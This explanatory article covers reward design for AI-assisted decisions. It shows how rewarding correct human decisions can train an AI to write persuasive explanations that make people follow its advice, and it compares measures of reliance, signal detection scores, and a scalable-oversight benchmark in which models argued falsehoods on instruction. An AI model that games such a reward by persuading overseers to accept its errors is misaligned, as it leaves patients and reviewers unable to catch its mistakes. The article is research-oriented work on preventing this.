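# Weighting decision-accuracy rewards toward cases where the AI is wrong

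## How a reward for correct decisions becomes a reward for agreement

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer, often with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to read scans, and content moderators and fact-checkers use them to review material. A developer who wants useful explanations can train the AI by rewarding it whenever the person it advised decides correctly. But if the AI is right in most cases, the correct decision is usually to agree with it. The AI can therefore earn most of the reward with explanations that persuade people to agree, and it gains little from explanations that expose its mistakes. Error-weighted rewards are meant to correct this by giving more weight to correct decisions made when the AI's advice was wrong.

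In a hypothetical skin clinic, an AI examines a photograph of a mole and recommends a biopsy or no biopsy, with a few sentences of reasons. A doctor reads the recommendation and the reasons, looks at the mole and decides. Later the clinic learns which decision was right, and the developer gives the explanation a reward of 1 if the doctor decided correctly and 0 if not. This is a plain accuracy reward because every case counts equally.

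### Training on the reward

The developer trains the model with reinforcement learning. For each photograph, the model writes several different explanations. The developer scores each one by the decision it leads to, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring explanations more likely. After many rounds, the model writes the kind of explanation that scores well.

Doctors can't review every draft, so a simulator may have to supply the scores. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who judged whether short texts were written by a person or an AI. They used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people decide after reading a given text and explanation. A language model then wrote eight explanations for each text, and the simulator scored each one by the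 predicted chance of a correct human decision (strictly, the logarithm of that chance, which gives the same ranking). The explanations pointed out features of the text without giving a verdict, so readers had no explicit recommendation to accept. The clinic's doctor does get a recommendation, and accepting it is the easiest way for her to be right.

### Four outcomes and one formula

The AI's advice is right or wrong, and the doctor follows it or overrides it. An override is a final decision that differs from the advice.

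| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (AI-right case) | Correct decision | Wrong decision |
| Advice is wrong (AI-wrong case) | Wrong decision | Correct decision: a correct override |

The clinic's doctors choose between only two options, so every override of wrong advice is correct. With more options, a doctor might override a wrong diagnosis with another wrong one.

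Three numbers describe how often each outcome occurs. AI accuracy, *p*, is the share of all cases that are AI-right, which makes 1 − *p* the error rate. The acceptance rate, *a*, is the share of AI-right cases on which the doctor's final decision is correct. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of AI-wrong cases on which her final decision is correct. AI-right cases make up *p* of the total and she gets *a* of them right; AI-wrong cases make up the remaining 1 − *p* and she gets *d* of them right. Adding the two gives

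team accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

Now suppose that the AI is right on 95% of moles and that the clinic sees 1,000 of them. A conscientious doctor accepts 96% of the correct recommendations, which gives 912 correct decisions out of 950, and catches 40% of the wrong ones, which gives 20 out of 50. Her total is 932, or 93.2%. A colleague who accepts every recommendation scores 950, or 95%, without catching any mistakes. She scores lower because she overrode 38 correct recommendations and caught only 20 mistakes. To match his score, she would have to catch 38 of the 50 mistakes, or 76%.

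Under this formula, one extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.95 points of team accuracy and one extra point of detection adds 0.05, so acceptance counts 19 times as much. As the AI gets more accurate, the reward depends less on people catching its mistakes. The ratio of the two effects is *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 when the AI is right half the time, 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, split the formula further for a person who forms an opinion before seeing the advice. They assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, and that human and AI mistakes are independent. The acceptance rate *a* is then *h*, the person's accuracy without help, plus the share of their own errors that people correct by taking good advice. The detection rate *d* is *h* minus the share of their own correct answers that they give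 up for bad advice. On these assumptions, advice can only raise accuracy when the AI is right (*a*) and only lower it when the AI is wrong (*d*).

The same paper shows how the weighting can determine which of two methods looks better. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks any tie. Across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions, the AI was right 77% of the time. The tie-break procedure did 10.4 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. Overall it was 4.45 points ahead, because cases where the AI was right were more than three times as common. If the two groups had counted equally, it would have been slightly behind. The mix of cases decided this result, since no explanation had persuaded anyone in the tie-break procedure.

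### Why training finds the shortcut

An explanation can earn reward by helping the doctor tell good recommendations from bad ones, or by making her more willing to follow all of them. Suppose she follows the same fraction *f* of right and wrong recommendations. Then *a* = *f* and *d* = 1 − *f*, so team accuracy is *p*·*f* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*). At *p* = 0.95, raising *f* by one percentage point raises team accuracy by 0.9 points, even though it lowers detection by a full point.

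This can happen without any developer intending it. Of eight explanations sampled for each photograph, the most convincing one scores best on about 19 photographs in 20, and each time the update strengthens whatever made it convincing. On the twentieth photograph it scores worst, and a single update pushes the other way. The developer scores the explanations using the right answer, which the model doesn't have when it writes them. Unless something in the photograph suggests that the recommendation is doubtful, the model cannot be convincing only when the recommendation is right.

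Where such a signal exists, the plain reward can do better than this. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained with decision accuracy as its reward. It chose among four kinds of help, including an explanation without a recommendation and advice shown only on request, based partly on the AI's uncertainty and how much the person enjoyed hard thinking. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people who worked with the system decided more accurately than people who had other kinds of AI support. They also achieved complementarity, meaning that person and AI together did better than either alone. So a plain accuracy reward does not have to lead people to approve whatever the AI recommends. That outcome is most likely when the AI is very accurate,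 its errors are hard to tell from its correct answers, and explanations can improve decisions mainly by persuading people to agree.

### The doctor faces the same sum

A clinic that pays its doctors for each correct decision gives them the same incentive as the reward gives the model, and doctors also have to spend effort on checking. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model the choice between accepting the AI's answer and working the case out alone. A correct decision earns γ, a wrong one loses β, and working the case out takes effort worth λ. A rational person accepts the advice whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least her own chance minus λ/(γ + β). If γ and β are both 1 and λ is 0.1, she accepts advice from an AI that is up to 5 percentage points less accurate than she is. A rational doctor who would be right 80% of the time alone therefore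 defers to an AI that is right only 76% of the time, because the extra accuracy is worth less to her than the effort.

The problem grows as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study workers who never reject good advice and who catch errors only by making an effort. Workers who make no effort submit the AI's output unchanged, which gives an accuracy of exactly *p* in the notation above. They prove that if pay rises linearly with correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − *p*), so halving the AI's error rate doubles that minimum. Under more sophisticated formulas based on accuracy alone, the required payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School had already found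 a version of this result, which Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents as the "human-AI contracting paradox".

### Why it matters if agreement is usually right

A sceptic could reply that 95% is a good score, and that a doctor who is less accurate than the AI ought to defer to it. This is partly right, because checking takes time and isn't worth it when errors are rare enough. Lijo (2026) calculates the threshold in *Counting the Bandages*. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that was missed, checking is no longer worth the time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

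The clinic's 5% is well above it. The colleague who signs everything contributes nothing to his 95%, since without him the clinic would still get 950 correct decisions and 50 wrong ones. The doctor is there to catch those 50, yet the plain accuracy reward takes only 5 points off his score for missing all of them. It also counts a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equally bad, which no clinic would. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes a similar point about research practice, noting that people who follow a highly accurate system on everything can score well while "merely complying with the system". Of the 22 studies it reviews, 16 measured decision accuracy, which cannot distinguish compliance from judgment.

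Somebody who always agrees with the AI can match its accuracy but never exceed it, so counting the people who do exceed it is a useful check on whether an explanation helps readers contribute their own judgment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 19 of 80 participants who read extremely persuasive explanations were more accurate than the AI, as were 18 of 80 who read mildly persuasive ones. The share was higher among participants who saw only the prediction or a neutral explanation. The comparison was exploratory, so the evidence is only suggestive, but this is the pattern one would expect if persuasion displaces independent judgment.

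Better AI will not make the remaining errors easier to catch, either. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that mistakes become harder to detect as a system's outputs grow more convincing, while legal and social reasons for human oversight remain. A reviewer who believes that errors are rare may also stop looking. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafting AI erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The test covered one AI model under stated costs, so it is weak evidence of how a doctor would behave.

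### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. The conscientious doctor overrelies in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong and underrelies in 4% of the cases where it is right. Her colleague overrelies in 100% and never underrelies. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that both failings make the team worse. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

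Some researchers set a higher bar for overreliance. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) defines a person as overreliant only when she follows advice on a problem she would have solved better on her own. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) applies a similar test to groups. The researchers asked people to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, and counted overreliance only where assistance made people do significantly worse than those without it on cases where the AI was wrong.

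Whether people overrelied on the AI can depend on how overreliance is defined. In one of their conditions, people saw the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered, without its conclusion, and were correct on 64.0% of AI-wrong cases. People without help were correct on 61.5%. If every wrong decision on an AI-wrong case counts as overreliance, the rate is 36%. By the comparative definition there was none, since those people would have done no better alone. The comparative definition isolates the harm done by the advice, but it requires an unaided baseline. The simple definition requires only the final decision and the right answer, but it includes some mistakes that people would have made anyway. Two newer measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, address this by taking into account what people thought before they saw the advice.

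### The remedies

The mildest remedy is separate scoring, which reports *a* and *d* side by side so that a gain in one cannot hide a failure in the other. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows the benefit. On questions where an AI had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

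Reweighting changes the reward so that correct decisions count for more when the AI is wrong. The balanced reward, (*a* + *d*)/2, gives cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong equal total weight. Resampling and planting errors change the cases. Resampling shows people more of the AI's real mistakes, and planting errors puts deliberate mistakes into its answers, as Hunter and colleagues propose for testing staff at work. Payment for correct overrides changes what the person earns. Yin and colleagues would pay a bonus for each planted error that a worker corrects, while Holstein and colleagues would pay for correct answers that people work out for themselves, even when those answers match the AI's.

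## Measures that separate catching mistakes from following advice

A developer who wants to reward people for catching an AI's mistakes needs a way to measure it. Several measures exist, but on most of them a person can get a perfect score through a simple habit, such as always agreeing with the AI or always rejecting its advice. This weakness matters only when the measure is used as a reward.

### Accuracy on right and wrong advice

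The simplest measures are the two rates from the accuracy formula, the acceptance rate *a* and the detection rate *d*. A reward needs both, because accepting everything gives a perfect *a* and, when there are only two options, rejecting everything gives a perfect *d*.

Appropriate reliance can rise without evidence that people have become better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that draws on several kinds of input, adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave separate ones. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice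 from bad.

Which rate matters more depends on the human's role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error detection from synergy. Error detection means spotting bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy is a more demanding goal that also requires people to leave good outputs alone.

### Agreement and switching

Some measures leave out the right answer altogether. Raees and Papangelis found two of them in eight studies each, out of the 22 they reviewed:

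agreement rate = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

switch rate = changes of mind to match the advice ÷ cases in which the first answer differed from it

Both measures show how much influence the AI has. They would make very poor rewards, since a person who does whatever the AI recommends scores 100% on each. They are also hard to interpret as descriptions. A switch rate of 75% could belong to someone who took all the good advice and refused all the bad, or to someone who switched at random 75% of the time.

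### RAIR and RSR

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use both the correct answer and the person's first answer. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and may then change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) lists the four outcomes that the measures count, all from cases where only the person or only the AI is right at first.

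| First answer | Advice | She keeps her answer | She switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the first row in which she switches. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of the second row in which she holds firm:

RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

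RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

Suppose a second skin clinic has an AI that is right on 900 of 1,000 moles, and its doctor writes down her own answer before seeing the recommendation. On the 900 AI-right cases her first answer is wrong 200 times, and she switches on 150 of those, so her RAIR is 0.75. On the 100 AI-wrong cases her first answer is right 60 times, and she keeps it on only 15, so her RSR is 0.25. If she never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, she ends up with 700 + 150 + 15 = 865 correct decisions, or 86.5%. In general, for this clinic,

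team accuracy = 0.70 + 0.20 × RAIR + 0.06 × RSR.

If her RSR rises from 0.25 to 0.75, she catches 45 of the AI's mistakes instead of 15, and her accuracy rises to 89.5%. If her RAIR rises to 1 instead, her accuracy rises to 91.5%, but she still misses 85 of the AI's 100 mistakes. A plain accuracy reward would therefore be higher for the second improvement.

The table compares her with two people who have the same first answers but a fixed habit.

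| Measure | The doctor | Always takes the advice | Always keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 86.5% | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Acceptance rate (*a*) | 94.4% | 100% | 77.8% |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 15% | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | 93.5% | 100% | 74.0% |
| Switch rate | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy where the first answer and the advice differ | 63.5% | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| RAIR | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
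| RSR | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The second-last column shows why it would be a mistake to reward most of these measures. Even accuracy on disagreements, which five studies in the review used to measure appropriate reliance, favours a person who always defers to the AI, because the AI is right in 200 of the 260 disagreements.

RAIR alone rewards always switching, and RSR alone rewards never switching. Their average is harder to game, because both of these habits score 0.5. The doctor also scores 0.5. She switches on 75% of disagreements when the AI is right and on 75% when it is wrong, so she is no better at telling the two apart than someone who switches at random 75% of the time. Only someone who switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong can score above 0.5.

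Published overreliance figures also need care because their denominators differ. The doctor gives up a right answer for wrong advice 45 times. That is 75% of the cases in which she could have done so, but 17% under Raees and Papangelis's formula, which divides by all 260 disagreements. Counting every wrong decision she makes when the AI is wrong gives 85%.

### Why one score is not enough

The experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows how misleading RSR can be on its own. They asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using ten symptoms that did not clearly point to any one of them. Each participant worked with two AI models in random order. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. The "class imbalance" in the study's subtitle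 refers to this uneven mix of diseases in the training data. Both models were right equally often in the experiment, since participants saw 30 correct and 30 incorrect recommendations from each.

With the balanced model, average RAIR was 0.55 and average RSR was 0.58. With the dengue-heavy model, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75. When using the dengue-heavy model, 39 of the 46 participants mainly stuck to their own answers and ignored good advice as well as bad, compared with 7 when using the balanced model. Ignoring the model was fairly sensible, since the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. But a developer who looked only at RSR would wrongly conclude that the biased model made people better at resisting bad advice.

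The two averages for the biased model add up to only 0.87, which is worse than a fixed habit would achieve. The bias also affected people who were resisting the advice. They diagnosed dengue more often as the session went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing a recommendation.

The participants were laypeople, the patients came from synthetic data, and everyone received the small accuracy bonus regardless of performance. More importantly, the AI was wrong half the time, which is very different from being wrong on 5% of moles. The study is good evidence that RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions, but it provides little evidence about how people behave when errors are rare.

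### What RAIR and RSR leave out

Both scores require the person to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. In the original clinic, the doctor sees the mole and the recommendation together, so nobody can tell whether the recommendation persuaded her or she would have made the same decision alone. Most researchers avoid this problem by having people answer first, as in 20 of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, but few workplaces do this.

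The scores also exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. In the second clinic, that removes 740 cases, including 40 of the AI's 100 mistakes. The doctor and the AI both make these 40 mistakes, which are arguably the ones she most needs help with. If an explanation made her notice one, the detection rate would rise but RSR would not change. Raees and Papangelis found two studies that use a rarer approach, which they call the dominance view. It classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final decision, so it includes the shared mistakes.

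The remaining cases can be few. The doctor's RSR uses only 60 of the 1,000 cases, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 6 for her RAIR. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the other proportions stayed the same, 1,000 moles would yield six usable cases for RSR. A participant in an experiment who judges 60 cases with a 90% accurate AI would yield three or four. Researchers can get more of these cases by showing as much wrong advice as right, as von Felten and colleagues did, but participants are then using a much less accurate AI and may learn to distrust it.

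These measures all depend on the advice being clearly right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that there is often no fixed right answer to compare generative AI's output with, and that measures for such cases are largely missing.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A person can catch more mistakes by getting better at recognising them or simply by becoming more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, gives each of these its own number. It assumes that every recommendation leaves the checker with some impression of how likely it is to be wrong, and that she overrides it when the impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impression that wrong advice makes and the average impression that right advice makes, in units of their spread. The criterion, *c*, is the position of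 her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the pair to study when language models act, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

*H* is the share of errors the checker corrects, and *FA* is the share of correct items she changes. The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With two options, *H* is the detection rate *d* and *FA* is 1 − *a*.

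The conscientious doctor in the first clinic caught 40% of the AI's mistakes and overrode 4% of its correct recommendations. Her sensitivity is 1.5 and her criterion is 1.0, which is positive because she is slow to override. If she moved her threshold to the midpoint without getting any better at reading moles, she would catch about 77% of the mistakes, or 39 out of 50. She would score much higher on a reward for detection alone, even though she would also override about 216 correct recommendations instead of 38.

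Moving the threshold leaves *d*′ unchanged, so a reward for *d*′ would give her no reason to move it, even to a more sensible place. The right place depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes.

Rare errors cause trouble here too. If a checker catches none of the errors, or all of them, *z* is infinite, and the usual correction is to add one half to each count and one to each total. With 50 wrong recommendations and 950 right ones, this correction gives the colleague in the first clinic who signs everything a *d*′ of about 0.9, even though he isn't distinguishing wrong recommendations from right ones. His score is above zero only because the numbers of wrong and right cases are unequal. The paper advises estimating sensitivity across several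 tests, which helps with small samples, but anyone using *d*′ as a reward would also need to check how it scores a person who approves everything.

Sensitivity and criterion help explain Berger and colleagues' tie-break results. When people disagreed with the AI's advice, they adopted it 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. In the tie-break procedure, a second person judged the contested case without seeing the advice. That person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. A rough calculation from these averages gives similar sensitivities for the advised people (0.43) and the tie-breakers (0.48), but much more different criteria (−0.63 and 0.31). On these figures, the procedure gained mainly because it sided with the AI more often. In Berger and colleagues' own model, ordinary advice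 gave weaker results both because people used it too little and because they discriminated poorly between good and bad advice.

Poor sensitivity can have several causes. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring an AI as signal detection, say an overseer must have the relevant information available, notice it, and interpret it correctly. If an AI's explanation leaves out the one feature of a mole that counts against its diagnosis, the overseer lacks relevant information, however carefully she reads the explanation.

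### Loss from relying too much, and loss from relying at the wrong times

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar distinction, but measure relying too little and relying too much by how much each lowers performance. They start from a contradiction in the usual definitions. A person who does worse with AI help than the AI does alone has apparently relied on it too little. Yet studies of such teams often trace the losses to people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

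Their solution is to compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's advice, and always picks whichever answer has the better chance of being right. The framework uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the score the ideal decision-maker would get if she had to side with the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.
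- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

Two losses follow, each as a fraction of the most that combining the person and the AI could add:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

For the doctor in the second clinic, the baseline is the AI's 900 correct decisions. If a perfect reading of each mole would reveal who was right, the benchmark is 960, because only the 40 cases that both the doctor and the AI got wrong could not be corrected. The doctor sided with the AI in 195 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who switched to the AI's answer equally often would do so only when the AI was right, and would score 955. Reliance loss is therefore 5/60, or 0.08, and discrimination loss is 90/60, or 1.5. By this account the doctor relied on the AI slightly too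 little, since the ideal number of switches was 200, but almost all of her loss came from switching on the wrong cases.

Now suppose instead that nothing in the photographs or in her own answers gives any clue to who is right. The best policy is to side with the AI every time, which scores 900. Siding with it in 75% of disagreements can then yield at most 865 on average, which is what she scored, so her entire shortfall comes from relying on the AI too little. The same behaviour gets opposite diagnoses depending on how much information the cases gave about who was right, and researchers rarely know that. Guo and colleagues therefore use two estimates. The generous one treats every case as if its outcome were knowable, and the cautious one groups similar cases and lets the ideal decision-maker learn only from the groups. Their main results use the generous estimate, and they report that the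 cautious one supports the same conclusions.

The framework is a good diagnostic tool, but neither loss would work alone as something to minimise. A person can avoid all discrimination loss by accepting every recommendation, because there is only one way to accept everything, and can avoid all reliance loss by switching on the right number of cases, picked at random. The two losses add up to the distance from the best possible payoff, and if every correct decision has the same payoff, minimising that sum is equivalent to using the plain accuracy reward.

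Guo and colleagues used it to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In the first, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced that loss. In the second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people added anything.

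In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who gave their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start. Asking for a first answer, as RAIR and RSR require, may therefore change the behaviour they are supposed to measure.

### Agent score difference

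The measures so far describe what a person does with the advice she gets. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, look at the incentive on the other side: if an AI wants a judge to agree with it, does it do better by arguing for the truth or for a falsehood? Their agent score difference is

log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing an AI argue for it. The two come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29, so the AI gains a little by being truthful.

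To show why accuracy is the wrong target, the paper describes a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it completely. In a quick trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it wrote would have been right just as often, and would have beaten weak judges who tried to assess the arguments. But OpenTrust's agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge would have believed an argument for the wrong answer just as fully.

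The formula doesn't include the share of cases in which the AI is right, so a more accurate AI cannot inflate the score. But the logarithm can reward a judge who believes almost nothing. A judge who gives the truth a probability of 0.02 and a lie 0.001 scores about 3.0, ten times the score in the first example. For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on squared errors, which equals twice the gap between the two probabilities. Under that version, the sceptical judge scores 0.04 and the judge in the first example scores 0.4.

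The experiment used 100 mathematics problems, one judge model (GPT-4o mini), and five set-ups of three stronger models, some of which had a calculator. Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers, scored between 1.37 and 1.42. The judge scored 1.24 working alone and between 0.28 and 0.37 when it could question a single adviser.

These are small-scale results from models that are now well out of date. The agents also lied only because the researchers told them to, so the scores are informative only if models lie on instruction in much the same way as they would for their own reasons. Because the score is an average over questions, a procedure could score well and still let through one rare, catastrophic deception. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future work also look at the worst cases.

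## What changing the weights does, in theory

Paying more for correct decisions on AI-wrong cases lowers the amount of doubt at which it makes sense to override the AI. In its general form, an error-weighted reward is

reward = *w*ᵣ·*p*·*a* + *w*ₑ·(1 − *p*)·*d*

where a correct decision earns *w*ᵣ if the AI was right and *w*ₑ if it was wrong. Setting both weights to 1 gives the plain accuracy reward. Setting *w*ᵣ to 1/(2*p*) and *w*ₑ to 1/(2(1 − *p*)) gives the balanced reward, (*a* + *d*)/2. In the first clinic, where the AI is right on 95% of moles, the balanced weights are about 0.53 and 10, so catching a mistake earns 19 times as much as accepting a correct recommendation.

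### When overriding pays

Suppose the doctor has looked at the mole and read the explanation, and puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at *q*. If she accepts it, she earns *w*ᵣ with probability 1 − *q*. If she overrides it, she earns *w*ₑ with probability *q*. Overriding therefore pays better on average when *w*ₑ·*q* is greater than *w*ᵣ·(1 − *q*), which rearranges to

*q* > *w*ᵣ / (*w*ᵣ + *w*ₑ).

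With equal weights, the threshold is 50%, so she should override only if the AI is more likely wrong than right. With the balanced weights, the threshold equals 1 − *p*, the AI's error rate, which is 5% in this clinic. She then does best by overriding every recommendation that looks more likely than average to be wrong, including many that are probably correct. A model that writes explanations for her gets the highest reward by leading her to do this.

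The threshold is a special case of a standard result in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how a classifier should choose between two classes when its two kinds of mistake have different costs. In the simpler notation of *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008), the classifier should raise the alarm when the probability of a problem is at least FP/(FP + FN), where FP is the cost of a false alarm and FN the cost of a miss. For the doctor, a false alarm is overriding right advice and a miss is accepting wrong advice. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost much more.

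Only the ratio of the weights matters, and changing the mix of cases has the same effect as changing the ratio. Ling and Sheng state as a rule that costs and base rates are interchangeable. To move the threshold to 5% by resampling, a developer would keep all 50 of the AI-wrong moles and only 50 of the 950 AI-right ones.

With more than two options, let *s* be the chance that the doctor's replacement diagnosis is right, given that the AI is wrong. Overriding then earns only *w*ₑ·*q*·*s* on average, and the threshold rises to

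*q* > *w*ᵣ / (*w*ᵣ + *s*·*w*ₑ).

If the doctor finds the right replacement half the time, the threshold for overriding the AI rises from 50% to 67% under the plain reward and from 5% to 9.5% under the balanced one. The detection rate becomes the share of wrong recommendations she overrides multiplied by *s*, the chance that she finds the right replacement, so a doctor who overrides everything scores only *s*. An explanation that exposes a mistake without pointing towards the right answer receives a correspondingly smaller reward.

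### Four ways of using the same advice

The table compares four doctors who make two-option decisions with the same 95% accurate AI. The counts are averages per 1,000 moles.

| Behaviour | *a* | *d* | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice accepted | Team accuracy | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% | 0.50 |
| Selective | 0.98 | 0.50 | 19 | 25 | 95.6% | 0.74 |
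| Suspicious | 0.85 | 0.85 | 142.5 | 7.5 | 85.0% | 0.85 |
| Always override | 0.00 | 1.00 | 950 | 0 | 5.0% | 0.50 |

The balanced reward does what its supporters want at the extremes, since neither fixed habit scores above 0.50. But it also ranks the suspicious doctor well above the selective one, even though her accuracy is more than ten points lower. The suspicious doctor catches 17.5 more of the AI's mistakes but rejects 123.5 more of its correct recommendations. She is no better at telling mistakes from correct recommendations. Both doctors have a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 2.1, so they could be the same person using two different thresholds.

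That trade is worth making if a missed AI mistake does more than about seven times as much harm as a rejected correct recommendation. The problem with the balanced reward is that its ratio depends on the AI's accuracy, regardless of harm. The ratio is 19 to 1 because the AI is 95% accurate, and it would rise to 99 to 1 if the AI became 99% accurate, even though a missed mistake would be no more harmful.

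### How much people follow, and which advice

The suspicious doctor rejected so much of the AI's advice that she could not have matched its accuracy, however skilled she was. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) explain why in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* by separating the amount of reliance from its quality. They call the amount adherence, which is the same as the agreement rate. The quality depends on which recommendations a person follows. For two-option decisions, each level of adherence allows a range of accuracy, and the quality of reliance determines where in that range the person's accuracy falls.

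With a 95% accurate AI, anyone who follows between 5% and 95% of the advice will have an accuracy within five points of the percentage they follow. The suspicious doctor follows 81.5%, so her accuracy must lie between 76.5% and 86.5%, and her 85% is near the top of that range. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that nobody can beat the AI if they follow a smaller percentage of its advice than twice its accuracy minus 100%, which is 90% here. They also prove that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will never beat the AI on average, however much of the advice they follow.

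The framework also shows that accuracy can rise without people getting better at telling when the AI is right. In one hypothetical case, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow half its recommendations at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One explanation cuts adherence to 30%, and all the recommendations people follow are correct. Another raises adherence to 90%, but all the recommendations people override are correct too. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so a plain accuracy reward would score the two explanations equally, though only the first made people more discerning.

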